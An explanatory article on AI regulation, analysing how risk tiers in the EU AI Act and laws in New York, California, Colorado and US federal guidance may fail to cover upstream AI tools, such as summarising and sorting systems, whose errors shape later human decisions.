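# Upstream AI systems that escape risk tiers while shaping downstream harms

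## What upstream AI systems are and why risk tiers may miss them

An upstream AI system is one whose output reaches the people it affects only after other people or systems have acted on it. Many AI rules place systems in risk tiers, which are legal or organisational categories that determine how much regulation or checking a system gets. A system's tier usually depends on the first effect of its output. Critics argue that this misses systems whose harm occurs later. Defenders reply that the law should focus on whoever makes the final decision.

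Suppose a benefits office uses three AI tools to handle claims for disability support. A sorting tool reads each new claim and sends it to a routine queue or a complex one. A summarising tool condenses the medical file, which may run to sixty pages, into one page. A scoring tool uses the application form and the summary to rate how likely the applicant is to qualify. An official then reads the summary and the score and decides whether to pay. Suppose the summarising tool leaves out a specialist's letter, the only document showing that the applicant cannot work. The score comes out low, and the official, seeing nothing odd, refuses the claim.

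A pipeline is the whole chain from an AI output to its effect on someone, including the systems, people and checks along the way. The sorting and summarising tools are upstream systems in this pipeline. Strictly, the scoring tool is too, since an official acts on its score, though it is only one step from the decision. The official is a human intermediary, a person who receives an AI output and makes the next decision in the pipeline. There may also be later checks, which are any reviews, trials, tests or appeals that could catch the error before it does harm. For example, a supervisor might re-read one refusal in twenty, or the applicant might appeal. If nothing catches the error, the applicant goes months without income, which is the downstream harm.

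A system's proximate use is the first task its output serves, before anyone acts on the result. The sorting tool arranges a queue, the summarising tool shortens documents, and the scoring tool rates eligibility. Only the scoring tool sounds dangerous, but the mistake came from the summary. Whether a system is upstream also depends on where it sits in a decision process. If a patient used the same summarising software to read her own medical file, it would not be upstream of anyone else's decision about her.

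### How systems get their tier

The best-known risk tiers are in the EU's AI Act. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026) count three in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, though other writers count four. The Act bans systems with unacceptable risk and puts mandatory requirements on high-risk ones. All other systems are minimal risk and face no mandatory requirements. The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. Multiplying the two and adding up the results over everyone affected gives expected harm, which is the quantity that matters for the argument about upstream systems. But this is only one reading of the Act. Gasiola and colleagues point out that "combination" is open to interpretation, that the EU institutions have presented no specific method for the calculation, and that severity should probably come first.

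Legislators also had to draw the tiers in advance, based on what each kind of system generally does. Kaminski (2023), in *Regulating the Risks of AI*, places this in a wider turn towards risk regulation among American and European lawmakers. Lawmakers who take this approach typically assume that a technology will be used and try to fix its faults. Kaminski argues that the approach works best on problems that are easy to quantify. A letter missing from a summary is hard to quantify because usually nobody records the omission. Providers also have an incentive to seek a low tier. Gasiola and colleagues warn of "risk hacking", in which companies left to measure their own risks classify them too low.

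Organisations also run their own tier schemes. Liu, Saxena and Asthana (2026), in *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, score AI agents from one to three on twelve dimensions. An agent gets the lowest score for authority to act if it is "read-only or advisory", and the lowest score for autonomy if it needs a human in the loop for every action. The summarising tool would get both low scores. It would probably still land in the top tier, because a single high score is enough and medical files presumably count as regulated data. But it would be there because the files are sensitive, and its influence on the decision would have little to do with it. A tool that suggested research leads from public papers might well escape the top tier. The scheme does give a middling score on one dimension to chained workflows with possible domino effects, though, and a group of agents inherits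 the highest tier of any member.

### Misuse, full automation and general-purpose models

The benefits office used its summarising tool exactly as the vendor sold it, so this was not misuse, which requires someone to turn a system to a bad end or one its maker ruled out. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, observed that the usual division of AI risks into misuse and accidents draws attention to the last step in a causal chain, and that policy tends to focus there too. In one of their examples, about nuclear deterrence, AI helps one state track another's missile submarines. The other state might then fear losing its ability to retaliate and escalate first in a crisis, and the war that followed need not involve any AI system. They say it "remains to be seen" how plausible this is, and their concern extends beyond upstream outputs to competition and incentives generally.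 The missing letter would be an accident in their terms, but an inspector who looked only at the last step would see an official signing a form and could miss the tool's role.

Full automation removes the human from a decision, whereas upstream influence often works through one. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. *Is That Your Final Decision?* (Binns and Veale, 2021) examines how that rule applies when a decision has several stages. Human review may be adequate in general but still leave out some people. In the benefits office, this would happen if the sorting tool sent some claims down a track where no official looked closely at them. An early automated step may also rule out an outcome before a human reviews the case.

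In a review for Jotwell, Hildebrandt (2022) thinks Binns and Veale's most significant worry may be that the law focuses on the final decision in a chain and ignores how earlier automated steps shape the choices open to whoever makes it. Binns and Veale use stylised examples, so their article is good evidence that a rule about full automation can leave a gap, but it doesn't show how many people are affected. A system can also be upstream of a fully automated decision. If the score triggered the payment without an official, the summarising tool would still be upstream.

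People in AI policy also use "upstream" for the company that trains a general-purpose model, not the firms that build products on it. That use describes a supply chain, which is about what software went into a product, while a pipeline is about what outputs went into a decision. The summarising tool may well run on another company's language model, but it would be just as far upstream of the refusal if the office's own programmers had written it from scratch. A chatbot that gives its user bad medical advice directly is at the end of its pipeline, even if it is built on several licensed models. Much of the dispute over whether to govern models or their applications, which an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute reviews at length, is about the supply chain.

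### The argument in four premises

The case against use-based tiers runs as follows:

1. Risk tiers sort systems by proximate use.
2. An upstream output can change what happens to people at the end of the pipeline.
3. Human intermediaries do not reliably stop errors.
4. Later checks do not reliably catch the errors that human intermediaries let through.

Therefore, some systems with large expected harm sit in low tiers.

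In *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, Paz (2025) makes a claim close to the conclusion: a model that looks low-risk in isolation may produce high-risk outcomes once it is part of a larger decision pipeline. Paz adds that companies may split a high-risk system into modules to stay under a regulatory threshold. Both claims are based on how complex systems behave in general, so they are only reasonable hypotheses about AI. The four premises are claims about practice, and the following sections test each against evidence.

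How far tiers depend on proximate use varies by scheme. The EU classifies a system by the purpose its provider states, and the European Commission's *Essential Services* page separates tools much like those in the benefits office: routing an application to a case handler is not high-risk, summarising medical reports is exempt if the case handler reviews the relevant information, and scoring eligibility is high-risk. However, the Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treat tools as one system if they form part of a more complex system and their joint outputs materially influence an individual decision. If a vendor sold all three tools as a package, the scoring tool could therefore make the other two high-risk as well. That looks less certain if the office bought the tools separately.

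A scheme also doesn't have to classify systems by use alone. *AI and Human Oversight* (2025) proposes rating risk by "system influence", how much weight an AI output carries relative to other evidence, and by "decision consequence", which covers how severe and probable the harm is and whether anyone could detect the error in time. The summarising tool would rate high on system influence in an office where the official reads little else.

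One real case would establish that an upstream output can change an outcome. It is harder to establish how often this happens and how serious the effects are. The Knight essay uses Hurricane Katrina to illustrate the general point. After the levees broke, the response was a $14.5 billion flood control system, but the essay also attributes the harm to hollowed-out public services and crumbling infrastructure. It argues that AI governance repeats the mistake when each company reduces the hazards of its own component, because harm often comes from the way components, people and institutions interact. The analogy is a reason to examine whole pipelines, but it is not evidence of what an examination would find.

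Most of the disagreement is about the people and checks in between, and much depends on the word "reliably". Even a diligent official cannot notice a missing letter if she has only the one-page summary, but she can if she also opens the file. Hildebrandt mentions automation bias, the tendency to go along with what a machine suggests, but how much error gets past an official has to be measured rather than assumed. Later checks vary just as much. A supervisor who rereads the same summary will repeat the mistake, while an applicant may well expose it by appealing, provided the refusal gives her some idea of what went wrong and she has the stamina.

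Some invented numbers show how the pieces combine. Say the office handles 50,000 claims a year and the summarising tool drops something decisive from 1% of files. In 40% of those files the official wrongly refuses a claim that a complete summary would have led her to accept, and later checks correct a quarter of the wrong refusals before they do harm. Then:

50,000 × 0.01 × 0.40 × 0.75 = 150 people wrongly refused each year.

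If the official went wrong in only 5% of the affected files, the figure would fall to about 19. A critic could therefore defeat the argument by showing that one check, anywhere in the pipeline, catches nearly every error. But if two hundred such offices used the same tool with the same weakness, 150 wrong refusals would become 30,000. A clerk who wrote summaries by hand would also leave letters out, and the office may have made more or fewer than 150 wrong refusals before it bought the tool. A regulator can use expected harm to estimate how much damage passes through a system, but not to tell whether the system made matters worse.

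### The case for regulating the final decision

The strongest objection is that the law should regulate the final decision, because almost anything is upstream of something. The official also relied on a search engine, a spreadsheet and the scanner that turned the specialist's letter into text, and any of them could have lost a decisive fact. If contributing to a decision were enough to put a tool in a high tier, nearly every tool would be there, and regulators could no longer use the tier to decide where to look. Regulating so many tools at that level would also be expensive. Gasiola and colleagues describe the Act's lowest tier as a deliberate acceptance of risk, for systems where the impacts of regulation outweigh its benefits.

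By contrast, it is clear who makes the final decision. The benefits office has the whole file and the power to pay. If it must give reasons, answer appeals and compensate people for its mistakes, it has a strong motive to test the products it buys, including those legislators don't know about. These duties still apply when a vendor changes its technology. Kaminski's critique offers some support for this approach, as one of its objections is that the kind of risk regulation usually applied to AI lacks the feedback of tort liability, the law that lets injured people sue for compensation.

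The Knight essay also recommends that deployers, the organisations that use AI systems, assess particular use cases and leave systemic risks aside. But the essay counts the surrounding people and procedures as part of a use case, so an office that followed this advice would have to examine everything involved, including its summarising tool, and not only the signature.

The reply is less convincing where the decision-maker cannot see earlier errors. The benefits office can at least compare a sample of summaries with the files. But when a laboratory follows up a research lead an AI suggested, or a developer trains a model on data another model produced, there may be no single final decision to regulate, and the person harmed may be several organisations away. Even so, regulating anything before the final decision requires a rule for how far back to trace a harm, and that rule must let the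 office keep using its scanner without a risk assessment.

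## Classification by intended purpose in the EU AI Act

Article 6 of the EU's AI Act sets the rules for deciding whether a system is high-risk. Classification starts from the system's intended purpose, which the Act defines as the use its provider specifies in the instructions, sales material and technical documents, including the context and conditions of use. This definition is in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's copy of the Act with the July 2026 changes marked. The provider is whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A company that sells a summarising tool therefore writes most of the evidence used to classify it, perhaps years before any official reads one of the tool's summaries.

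Providers have limited freedom to define a system's intended purpose. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines of 19 May 2026, a tool sold for general use counts as high-risk if its documents don't consistently exclude high-risk uses, particularly where such uses are feasible and foreseeable. A disclaimer in the terms of service doesn't exempt a tool whose advertisements show it handling benefit claims. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but they are the most detailed official interpretation so far.

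### Two routes into the high-risk tier

Under the product route, an AI system is high-risk if it is, or is a safety component of, a product that is covered by certain EU product laws and needs a third-party assessment. Many medical devices are such products. A component counts as a safety component if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or if its failure would endanger people or property. The failure test is unusual in Article 6 because it depends on what happens when a system goes wrong. Software that cleans up sensor readings inside an infusion pump could be high-risk even though a different component sets the dose. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, kept this test but excluded components that serve only convenience, efficiency or similar ends and whose failure would endanger nobody. The product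 route does not cover the tools in the benefits office because they are not part of a product.

The other route to the high-risk tier is Annex III, which lists specific uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Point 5(a), the entry relevant to the benefits office, covers systems that public authorities, or contractors acting for them, use to evaluate people's eligibility for essential benefits and services, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. The Commission reviews the list every year and can add uses through secondary legislation. Until it does, an unlisted use, such as choosing which molecules a drug company should test, stays out of the tier unless the product route applies, however much harm it does downstream.

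The list covers some upstream systems by name. A credit agency's scoring system is high-risk even if the agency only passes the score to a lender, who makes the decision. The European Commission notes in its draft that the organisation running the system need not be the one using the score. The Court of Justice had already declined to treat a similar division of labour as decisive in its SCHUFA judgment on data protection. But the same part of the Commission's draft excludes software that groups a lender's customers, provided it is separate from the credit assessment. The Commission accepts that others may use the software's output downstream, but calls the software "an earlier step in the value chain".

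The classification of fraud detection systems depends heavily on the wording of each entry. In a benefits office, a system that flags suspicious applications is high-risk because a flag can lead to extra scrutiny, delay or refusal. In consumer credit, a system used mainly to detect fraud falls outside the entry, even if the lender also uses its output to judge creditworthiness. A false flag could harm an applicant in much the same way in both settings.

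### The four exemptions

A system on the list can still leave the high-risk tier under Article 6(3) if its intended task is one of the following:

- a narrow procedural task, such as turning scans into text or marking duplicate files
- improving the result of a human activity that is already complete, such as tidying the language of a promotion report after the manager has chosen the rating
- detecting patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing a completed assessment unless a human properly reviews it (a tool that spots inconsistencies in a teacher's grading is the standard example)
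- a preparatory task for an assessment on the list, such as indexing or searching files

These exemptions exist because such systems typically do not materially influence a decision, meaning they do not affect its substance and thereby its outcome. A provider needs to satisfy only one of them, and nobody has to separately assess whether the system poses a risk or estimate its expected harm. However, the European Commission wants authorities to read the exemptions narrowly and in light of the material-influence test. Osborne Clarke, in *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026), warned that they could be narrower than many providers expect.

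Adding a human reviewer doesn't lower a system's tier. Whether a use is on the list depends on the system's purpose, which a reviewer doesn't change, and the Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems anyway. Under the draft, a provider can cite the reviewer's role only as evidence that the system's task is procedural, preparatory or an improvement to finished work. A provider therefore can't make a scoring system low-risk just by having an official sign off on the result, which should reassure anyone who doubts that officials catch errors.

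Most upstream systems would rely on the exemption for preparatory tasks. Whether it applies depends on the task's role in the process and its "proximity to the final human decision", and these two factors can support different classifications. In one of the European Commission's examples, a system makes a first assessment of healthcare applications to determine whether an outside body should examine them in depth. This step is some way from the final decision, and a case handler decides whether to forward the application, but the system is high-risk because the first assessment is a decisive step. Proximity alone would be a poor test because a document lost from the file at the first step is missing from all the later ones, and the loss may be harder to notice the further away the final decision is.

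The draft also separates general information from advice about a particular case. A tool that gives an official the relevant legal provisions and internal guidelines may be preparatory, because it doesn't analyse the individual case. A chatbot that answers her legal questions about one applicant's claim is high-risk, even though she remains responsible for the decision. A chatbot that gives her the applicant's age, or some other fact from the file, is exempt if it doesn't evaluate eligibility and she must review its output. The difficulty is that a wrong age can defeat a claim as surely as a wrong legal opinion. The Commission can fairly reply that an age is much easier to check, and that a rule covering every source of facts would cover nearly every system the office uses.

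In the European Commission's draft example about visa files, a system can be exempt if it scans documents, converts them to text, files them in fixed folders and marks exact duplicates. The same does not apply if the system filters out or hides documents, ranks them in a way that evaluates them, or labels some of them "less useful". The Commission treats such labels as value judgements with a broader effect on the assessment. This distinction is sensible because it depends on how the output affects the information the official sees. Summarising tools fall on the non-exempt side because they leave information out.

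A system that profiles people cannot qualify for any of the four exemptions. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as health, work performance, economic situation or likely behaviour. Sorting people by age or height isn't necessarily profiling, since it may not involve prediction or judgement. The person profiled doesn't have to be the person the decision is about. A tool that checks a company's hiring decisions for unusual patterns might qualify for the third exemption, but not if it also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics.

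### The three tools under these rules

The scoring tool is high-risk, even though the official is free to ignore the score. It evaluates eligibility, which point 5(a) names, and its work isn't preparatory because it assesses a particular applicant. It probably also profiles her, since it uses information about her health to predict whether she will qualify.

The sorting tool seems to fall outside the high-risk list because it merely indicates who should handle an application and doesn't evaluate eligibility, but this depends on what happens in the two queues. If the complex queue goes to more experienced staff, the tool does what the European Commission had in mind. If applications in that queue face a six-month wait or a full investigation, the tool starts to resemble the fraud flag and the first assessment of healthcare applications, both of which are high-risk. Systems that assess eligibility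 and then prioritise applications because of staff shortages are also high-risk. A vendor has to classify its product before selling it, and may not know at that point how long the queues will be.

The summarising tool is the hardest case. It falls within point 5(a), and its exemption depends on the case handler reviewing the relevant information in the medical reports. The official in the running example read only the summary and the score, so she didn't meet this condition. But the classification depends on the tool's intended purpose, which depends on what the vendor wrote. The tool is probably exempt if the vendor instructs officials to check the reports. The exemption looks doubtful if the vendor promises in its brochure that nobody will need to open a sixty-page file again, because that describes a different purpose.

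It also isn't clear what reviewing "the relevant information" would involve. If the official has to read the whole file to find out what is relevant, the tool saves her little time. If she checks only the passages the summary mentions, she won't find the specialist's letter. The draft's treatment of interviews is more convincing. It exempts a system that transcribes and summarises a conversation between a case handler and an applicant, in so far as the handler was present and can check the result. The handler heard the conversation, so she has some chance of noticing what the summary left out.

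The exemption depends on officials reading the reports, but once a system is exempt, the Act's high-risk duties no longer apply to the provider or the deployer, so they don't require the office to make its officials read them. Administrative law might require it. Article 25 might also apply, since a deployer can acquire a provider's obligations by changing a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk. The definition of intended purpose includes the conditions of use, so an office that let its officials skip the reports has arguably changed the purpose. The European Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, and without them this interpretation is only an argument.

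### Tools that meet only on an official's desk

A vendor might try to keep a system out of the high-risk tier by selling it as several harmless-looking modules. The European Commission's rule on joint outputs is meant to prevent this by treating tools within a more complex AI system as one system. A module that would be exempt by itself then loses its exemption, and the same applies to groups of AI agents that act together for a high-risk purpose. A preparatory tool linked to a high-risk system can stay exempt only if it is genuinely separable and doesn't structure or feed outputs that materially influence how someone examines a case.

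In the benefits office, the summary feeds the score, so the rule should cover a package from one vendor that contains both tools. If the office bought the tools from two vendors and its own technicians connected them, the combination is the same, but it is less clear who is responsible for it. The vendor of the summarising tool may not know that the scoring tool exists. The office is the most likely candidate, because a public body that develops an AI system and puts it into service for its own use is a provider under the Act. However, it is unclear whether connecting two purchased tools counts as developing a system.

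Now suppose the two tools aren't connected. The scoring tool uses only the application form, another company's software produces the summary, and the official looks at both before she decides. The two outputs may influence her as much as they did when the tools were connected. But the rule covers tools that form part of a more complex AI system, which the Act defines as machine-based, and two separate tools don't become one machine-based system because an official consults both. The vendors also haven't split up a system to avoid the law.

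The text leaves some room for a wider reading, because one paragraph of the draft refers to a "complex system" without the word "AI" and the heading above the rule mentions products and services. A court concerned mainly with the effect on applicants could rely on this wording. It would still have to explain how a vendor, classifying its product before the first sale, could know what else an official would later read alongside it. The Act does anticipate unplanned interaction with other AI systems, but only in the definition of foreseeable misuse, which falls outside the intended purpose. The better view is that the rule doesn't cover separate providers whose tools are connected only by a person who reads the output of both.

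The summarising tool's classification may matter little in this office, because the scoring tool is high-risk anyway and the office must oversee it properly. However, an office that bought only the summarising tool and left eligibility decisions to its staff might have no high-risk system at all, and the summary could still omit the specialist's letter.

### Self-assessment and the public register

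The provider decides whether its own system is exempt. Before selling the system, it must write an assessment that describes the intended purpose, explains why the use is on the list, identifies the exemption and the reasons for claiming it, and shows that the system doesn't profile anyone. It must also register the system in a public EU database, which the European Commission encourages deployers to check before they buy.

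The 2026 amendment kept the register but deleted two items that the 2024 text required providers to supply: a short summary of the grounds for the exemption and the member states in which the system was available. The European Parliament and Council made this change even though they described registration as crucial for market surveillance and public accountability. National authorities can still ask for the full assessment, but an outsider who wants to know why a vendor considers its summarising tool harmless will learn less from the database than they would have under the original Act.

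The duty to register an exemption applies only to listed systems. The summarising tool would therefore have an entry, while the sorting tool, if it falls outside point 5(a), would need neither an assessment under Article 6 nor an entry in the register. This makes upstream systems harder to find, because those furthest from a listed use leave the fewest records.

Authorities can reassess a system, order the provider to make it comply, and impose penalties if the provider misclassified it to avoid the rules. These powers give some protection against the "risk hacking" that Gasiola and colleagues worry about, but they work best when something prompts an authority to investigate. Applicants who lose their benefits because of a missing letter will usually complain about the refusal, and may not know that a summarising tool exists.

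### Research, development and defence

Article 2 excludes some systems from the Act, so the classification rules in Article 6 never apply to them. One exclusion covers AI systems and models, "including their output", if they were built and put into use for the "sole purpose" of scientific research and development. An upstream system that a laboratory builds and uses solely to suggest research leads is therefore outside the Act, and so are its suggestions. A general chatbot that a chemist uses for the same job doesn't meet the "sole purpose" test, so the Act can apply to it, but suggesting research leads isn't on the Annex III list. Putting either tool in the high-risk tier would require a different kind of rule.

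A second exclusion covers research, testing and development on AI systems and models before they reach the market or enter service, except for testing in real-world conditions. How this applies to a model that a company uses internally to build its next one is less clear. Developing the next model is pre-market activity, but Osborne Clarke's text of the Act also defines putting a system into service to include supplying it for the company's own use. Even if the Act covers the internal model, writing code or designing experiments isn't in itself a listed use. The Act does regulate development in one respect, by setting quality criteria for the data that developers use to train and test high-risk systems. The provider of the high-risk system has to deal with any flaw in that data, whatever the risk tier of the system that generated it.

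The Act excludes AI systems that are sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. It also excludes systems that were never on the EU market if their output is used in the EU exclusively for those purposes. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's example of AI that tracks another state's submarines would be excluded, however its harm might unfold. If a system also has civilian uses, the word "exclusively" leaves those uses subject to the Act.

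### A later start and unfinished guidelines

The high-risk rules for Annex III systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The amendment moved that date to 2 December 2027, and the date for systems classified as high-risk through the product route to 2 August 2028. The European Parliament and Council blamed delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. According to the October 2026 update of European Parliament Research's briefing *AI Act* (2025), the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had so far published only one standard, on quality management.

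The guidelines are also late. Duball reported in *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* that the original deadline was February 2026. The consultation on the draft closed on 23 July, and Secure Privacy, a compliance company, wrote that the Commission had promised a final version by the end of the year. There was no sign of one by early December. The treatment of summaries and the rule on split systems could therefore still change.

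Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the amendment delayed those demands without fixing the problem. Anyone who agrees will be reluctant to add summarising and sorting tools to the high-risk tier. The objection is weaker against lighter duties, such as testing what summaries leave out, but the tier has no reduced set of duties for upstream systems.

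Older systems have even longer to comply. If a provider has lawfully put at least one unit of a high-risk system on the market before the new date, it can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. The benefits office could therefore buy a scoring tool in November 2027 and use it for more than two and a half years before the high-risk requirements applied, provided the vendor did not significantly change the design. Replacing the language model inside the tool might end the grace period early, if that counts as a significant change.

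## Legal tests of how much a system weighs in a decision

Classification under the EU AI Act depends largely on what a provider says its system is for. Several other laws apply to a system only if a decision depends heavily enough on its output. In principle, this approach suits upstream systems better, because a tool with a harmless-sounding purpose can still strongly influence a decision. How well it covers them depends largely on how much influence the law requires. The narrowest wording covers only decisions that software makes alone, and the widest covers any decision that software helps a person make.

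Hiring is a useful test case because nearly all of these laws cover it. Suppose a company receives 1,000 applications for one job. A shortlisting tool ranks them by predicted fit, a recruiter reads the top 50 and invites ten people to interview, and a manager hires one of them. The recruiter and the manager both make decisions after the tool ranks the applications, but nobody reads the bottom 950, so the ranking alone determines the outcome for those applicants.

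### Solely automated decisions and the SCHUFA ruling

Article 22 of the GDPR has the narrowest wording, because it covers only solely automated decisions. A lender could try to avoid it by having an employee make the final decision. A credit agency seemed able to avoid it even more easily, because it doesn't decide on loans at all.

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered whether producing a credit score could itself be an automated decision. A lender had refused a loan to a woman, known as OQ, after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her and for the erasure of entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its clients made the actual decisions. The data protection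 commissioner in Hesse rejected her complaint, and she appealed to a court in Wiesbaden, which referred the question to the Court of Justice.

The Court of Justice held that producing a credit score counts as the decision under Article 22 of the GDPR when the score plays a "determining role" in what the lender does. Article 22 applies when a decision is based solely on automated processing and has a significant effect. The judges read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a score, and SCHUFA's scoring was automated. They found the effect significant because the lender "draws strongly" on the score. According to the Wiesbaden court, a low score led to refusal in almost all cases.

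In SCHUFA, the judges asked whether the credit agency's scoring was automated and used the bank's behaviour as evidence that the score mattered. A loan officer who nearly always follows the score therefore makes it more likely that Article 22 of the GDPR applies, whereas on the usual reading her involvement would help show that the decision was not solely automated.

The judges were worried about a gap in protection. If scoring were only a "preparatory act", the agency would not have to explain the logic behind the score to the applicant, and the bank, which might have to, generally wouldn't have the information. After the ruling, an agency whose score plays a determining role can produce it only if a contract with the applicant makes it necessary, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the applicant explicitly consents.

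How far the ruling extends is less clear. Verfassungsblog (2023) pointed out that the score counted as a decision because of a factual finding about how lenders used it. The Court set no threshold, so nobody knows whether a score would still count if a low one led to refusal in 70% of cases. An agency that sold the same score to two banks could be making automated decisions about one bank's customers but not the other's, depending on how each bank used it, even though the agency controls neither bank.

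The ruling would be difficult to apply to the benefits office's summarising tool. A low score suggests refusal, but a summary that omits a specialist's letter doesn't visibly favour any outcome. Calling the summary a decision would require a broader definition than the judges used. The argument about a gap in protection was also based on the assumption that one organisation produced the score and another used it. That argument is weaker when an office runs its own scoring tool, because the applicant can ask that office for an explanation.

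### Replacing or outweighing human judgement

California's privacy regulator adopted rules in 2025 for technology that replaces, or substantially replaces, human decision-making in areas such as hiring and lending. Businesses must comply by 1 January 2027. A business substantially replaces human decision-making if it uses a tool's output without human involvement. Human involvement requires a person who knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. A tool reviewed in this way falls outside the rules, even if it determined much of what the reviewer saw. An earlier draft also covered tools whose output was a key factor in a human decision, but the regulator dropped that provision.

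New York City compares the tool's weight with the weight of everything else. Under the City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021), an employer can use an automated hiring tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for racial and gender bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. The law covers tools that "substantially assist or replace" discretionary decisions. In 2023 the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection limited that phrase to three situations:

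- the employer relies on the tool's output alone
- the output has more weight than any other criterion
- the employer uses the output to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including human judgement

The law can cover a tool used well before the final decision. In one of the department's examples, an employer that uses a tool only to screen CVs at an early stage still needs an audit. However, the tool's output must be a prediction or classification, such as a score, tag, recommendation or ranking. Tools that only transcribe or translate are outside the law, and a tool that writes a prose summary of a CV probably is too.

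Comparing weights can produce odd results. An employer needs an audit if it gives a tool's score 40% of the weight and an interview and a work sample 30% each. If it gives all three equal weight, it probably doesn't, although the score can still determine who gets the job. The official weights may also differ from actual practice. For example, a recruiter may say that the ranking counts for a third of the decision but never look past its first page. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) notes that two employers with identical tools can have different legal obligations because they organise their hiring differently.

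### What New York employers did

To see how employers responded, Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students act as job seekers in October and November 2023. The students searched the websites and online profiles of 391 employers, spending up to half an hour on each. Eighteen employers had posted audits and 13 had posted notices. Of the 267 with open jobs in the city, 14 had posted audits and 12 notices. The researchers also emailed employers, and 23 of the 26 that replied said the law didn't apply to them. One published an audit with a disclaimer that its tool wasn't covered. Some told applicants that they didn't rely solely on such tools, which is not enough to exempt them from the law.

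These figures are low, but they don't prove that employers were avoiding the law. Some may not have used a hiring tool or known about the law. Others may have sent notices only to applicants, and the students didn't apply. Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them, so an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer is exempt or breaking the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". Their sample also came mostly from employers that hire Cornell graduates, and the 26 that replied may not be typical even of those. One employer did change its behaviour, using hiring tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York City. That is a kind of avoidance, though the city may prefer it to using a tool without an audit.

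Employers may also have kept quiet for fear of being sued. Under a common rule of thumb, a tool may be discriminatory if it selects one group at less than 80% of the rate of the most selected group. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the published audits fell below that level. In a companion study, however, auditors described clients who had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. A better definition of which tools are covered wouldn't remove the incentive to keep quiet.

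Weak enforcement is another possible explanation. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the New York State Comptroller audited the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025. The department had found one problem among 32 companies, but RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the Comptroller's team found 17 instances of potential non-compliance that the department had missed. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) says the audit concluded that enforcement was "ineffective". The Comptroller's newsletter, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), said the department had particular trouble when employers didn't disclose that they used AI. Timko and Schmidt, whose firm sells bias audits, say the department has agreed to most of the recommendations.

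The evidence that the wording leads employers to avoid the law is only suggestive, because neither study shows how many employers reduced a tool's official weight to escape it. The rule does let an employer decide privately that it is exempt, and a department that relies on complaints is unlikely to find out.

### A principal basis, or more than a trivial factor

Memo M-25-21, which the Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025, sets a test for the US federal government's own use of AI. A system is high-impact, with or without human oversight, if its output is a "principal basis" for a decision or action with a significant effect on rights or safety. The wording appears wider than New York City's, because a decision can have more than one principal basis, but the memo doesn't define the phrase. An AI summary could qualify if an official read little else. Agencies must also presume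 that certain listed uses, including screening job applicants, are high-impact, and must document their reasons if they disagree.

Colorado's test is wider still. The state's 2024 AI law applied to systems that were a "substantial factor" in important decisions. Industry objected, and the AI company x.AI sued. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) then replaced that law. The governor signed the bill on 14 May 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless x.AI's challenge delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The new law covers technology that processes personal data and materially influences decisions about someone's education, employment, housing, finances, insurance, health care or public benefits. To "materially influence" a decision, a tool's output must meet both of these conditions:

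- It must be "a non-de minimis factor that is used in making a consequential decision", which means a factor that is more than trivial.
- It must also be an output that "affects the outcome of a consequential decision". It can do this by "constraining, ranking, scoring, recommending, classifying", or by some other means of "meaningfully altering how a consequential decision is made".

"Incidental, trivial, or clerical uses" don't count. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) says this threshold may be lower than the old "substantial factor" standard. That is plausible for the first condition, but the second could be hard to meet. If a rejected applicant had to prove that she would have been hired without the ranking, few could succeed. The examples in the definition suggest that she wouldn't need to, because ranking and constraining already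 change how an employer decides. The attorney general can settle such questions by adopting rules with presumptions, examples and objective indicators.

The law's exclusions matter as much as its threshold. It excludes tools used solely to summarise, organise, translate, draft, route or present information for human review, as well as routine administrative routing and fraud prevention. In the benefits office, the law would cover the scoring tool if a public office counts as a "person doing business in Colorado". It would probably exclude the sorting and summarising tools explicitly, however much they influenced the decision. An applicant could argue that the office doesn't use the summarising tool solely to inform a person, because the summary also feeds the scoring tool.

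Even if that argument succeeded, the vendor of the summarising tool might have no duties. Under Colorado's law, a company that markets a component for use in a covered system counts as a developer, but not if someone else builds the component into the system without the company's actual knowledge. The EU's draft guidelines leave such a vendor's position unclear.

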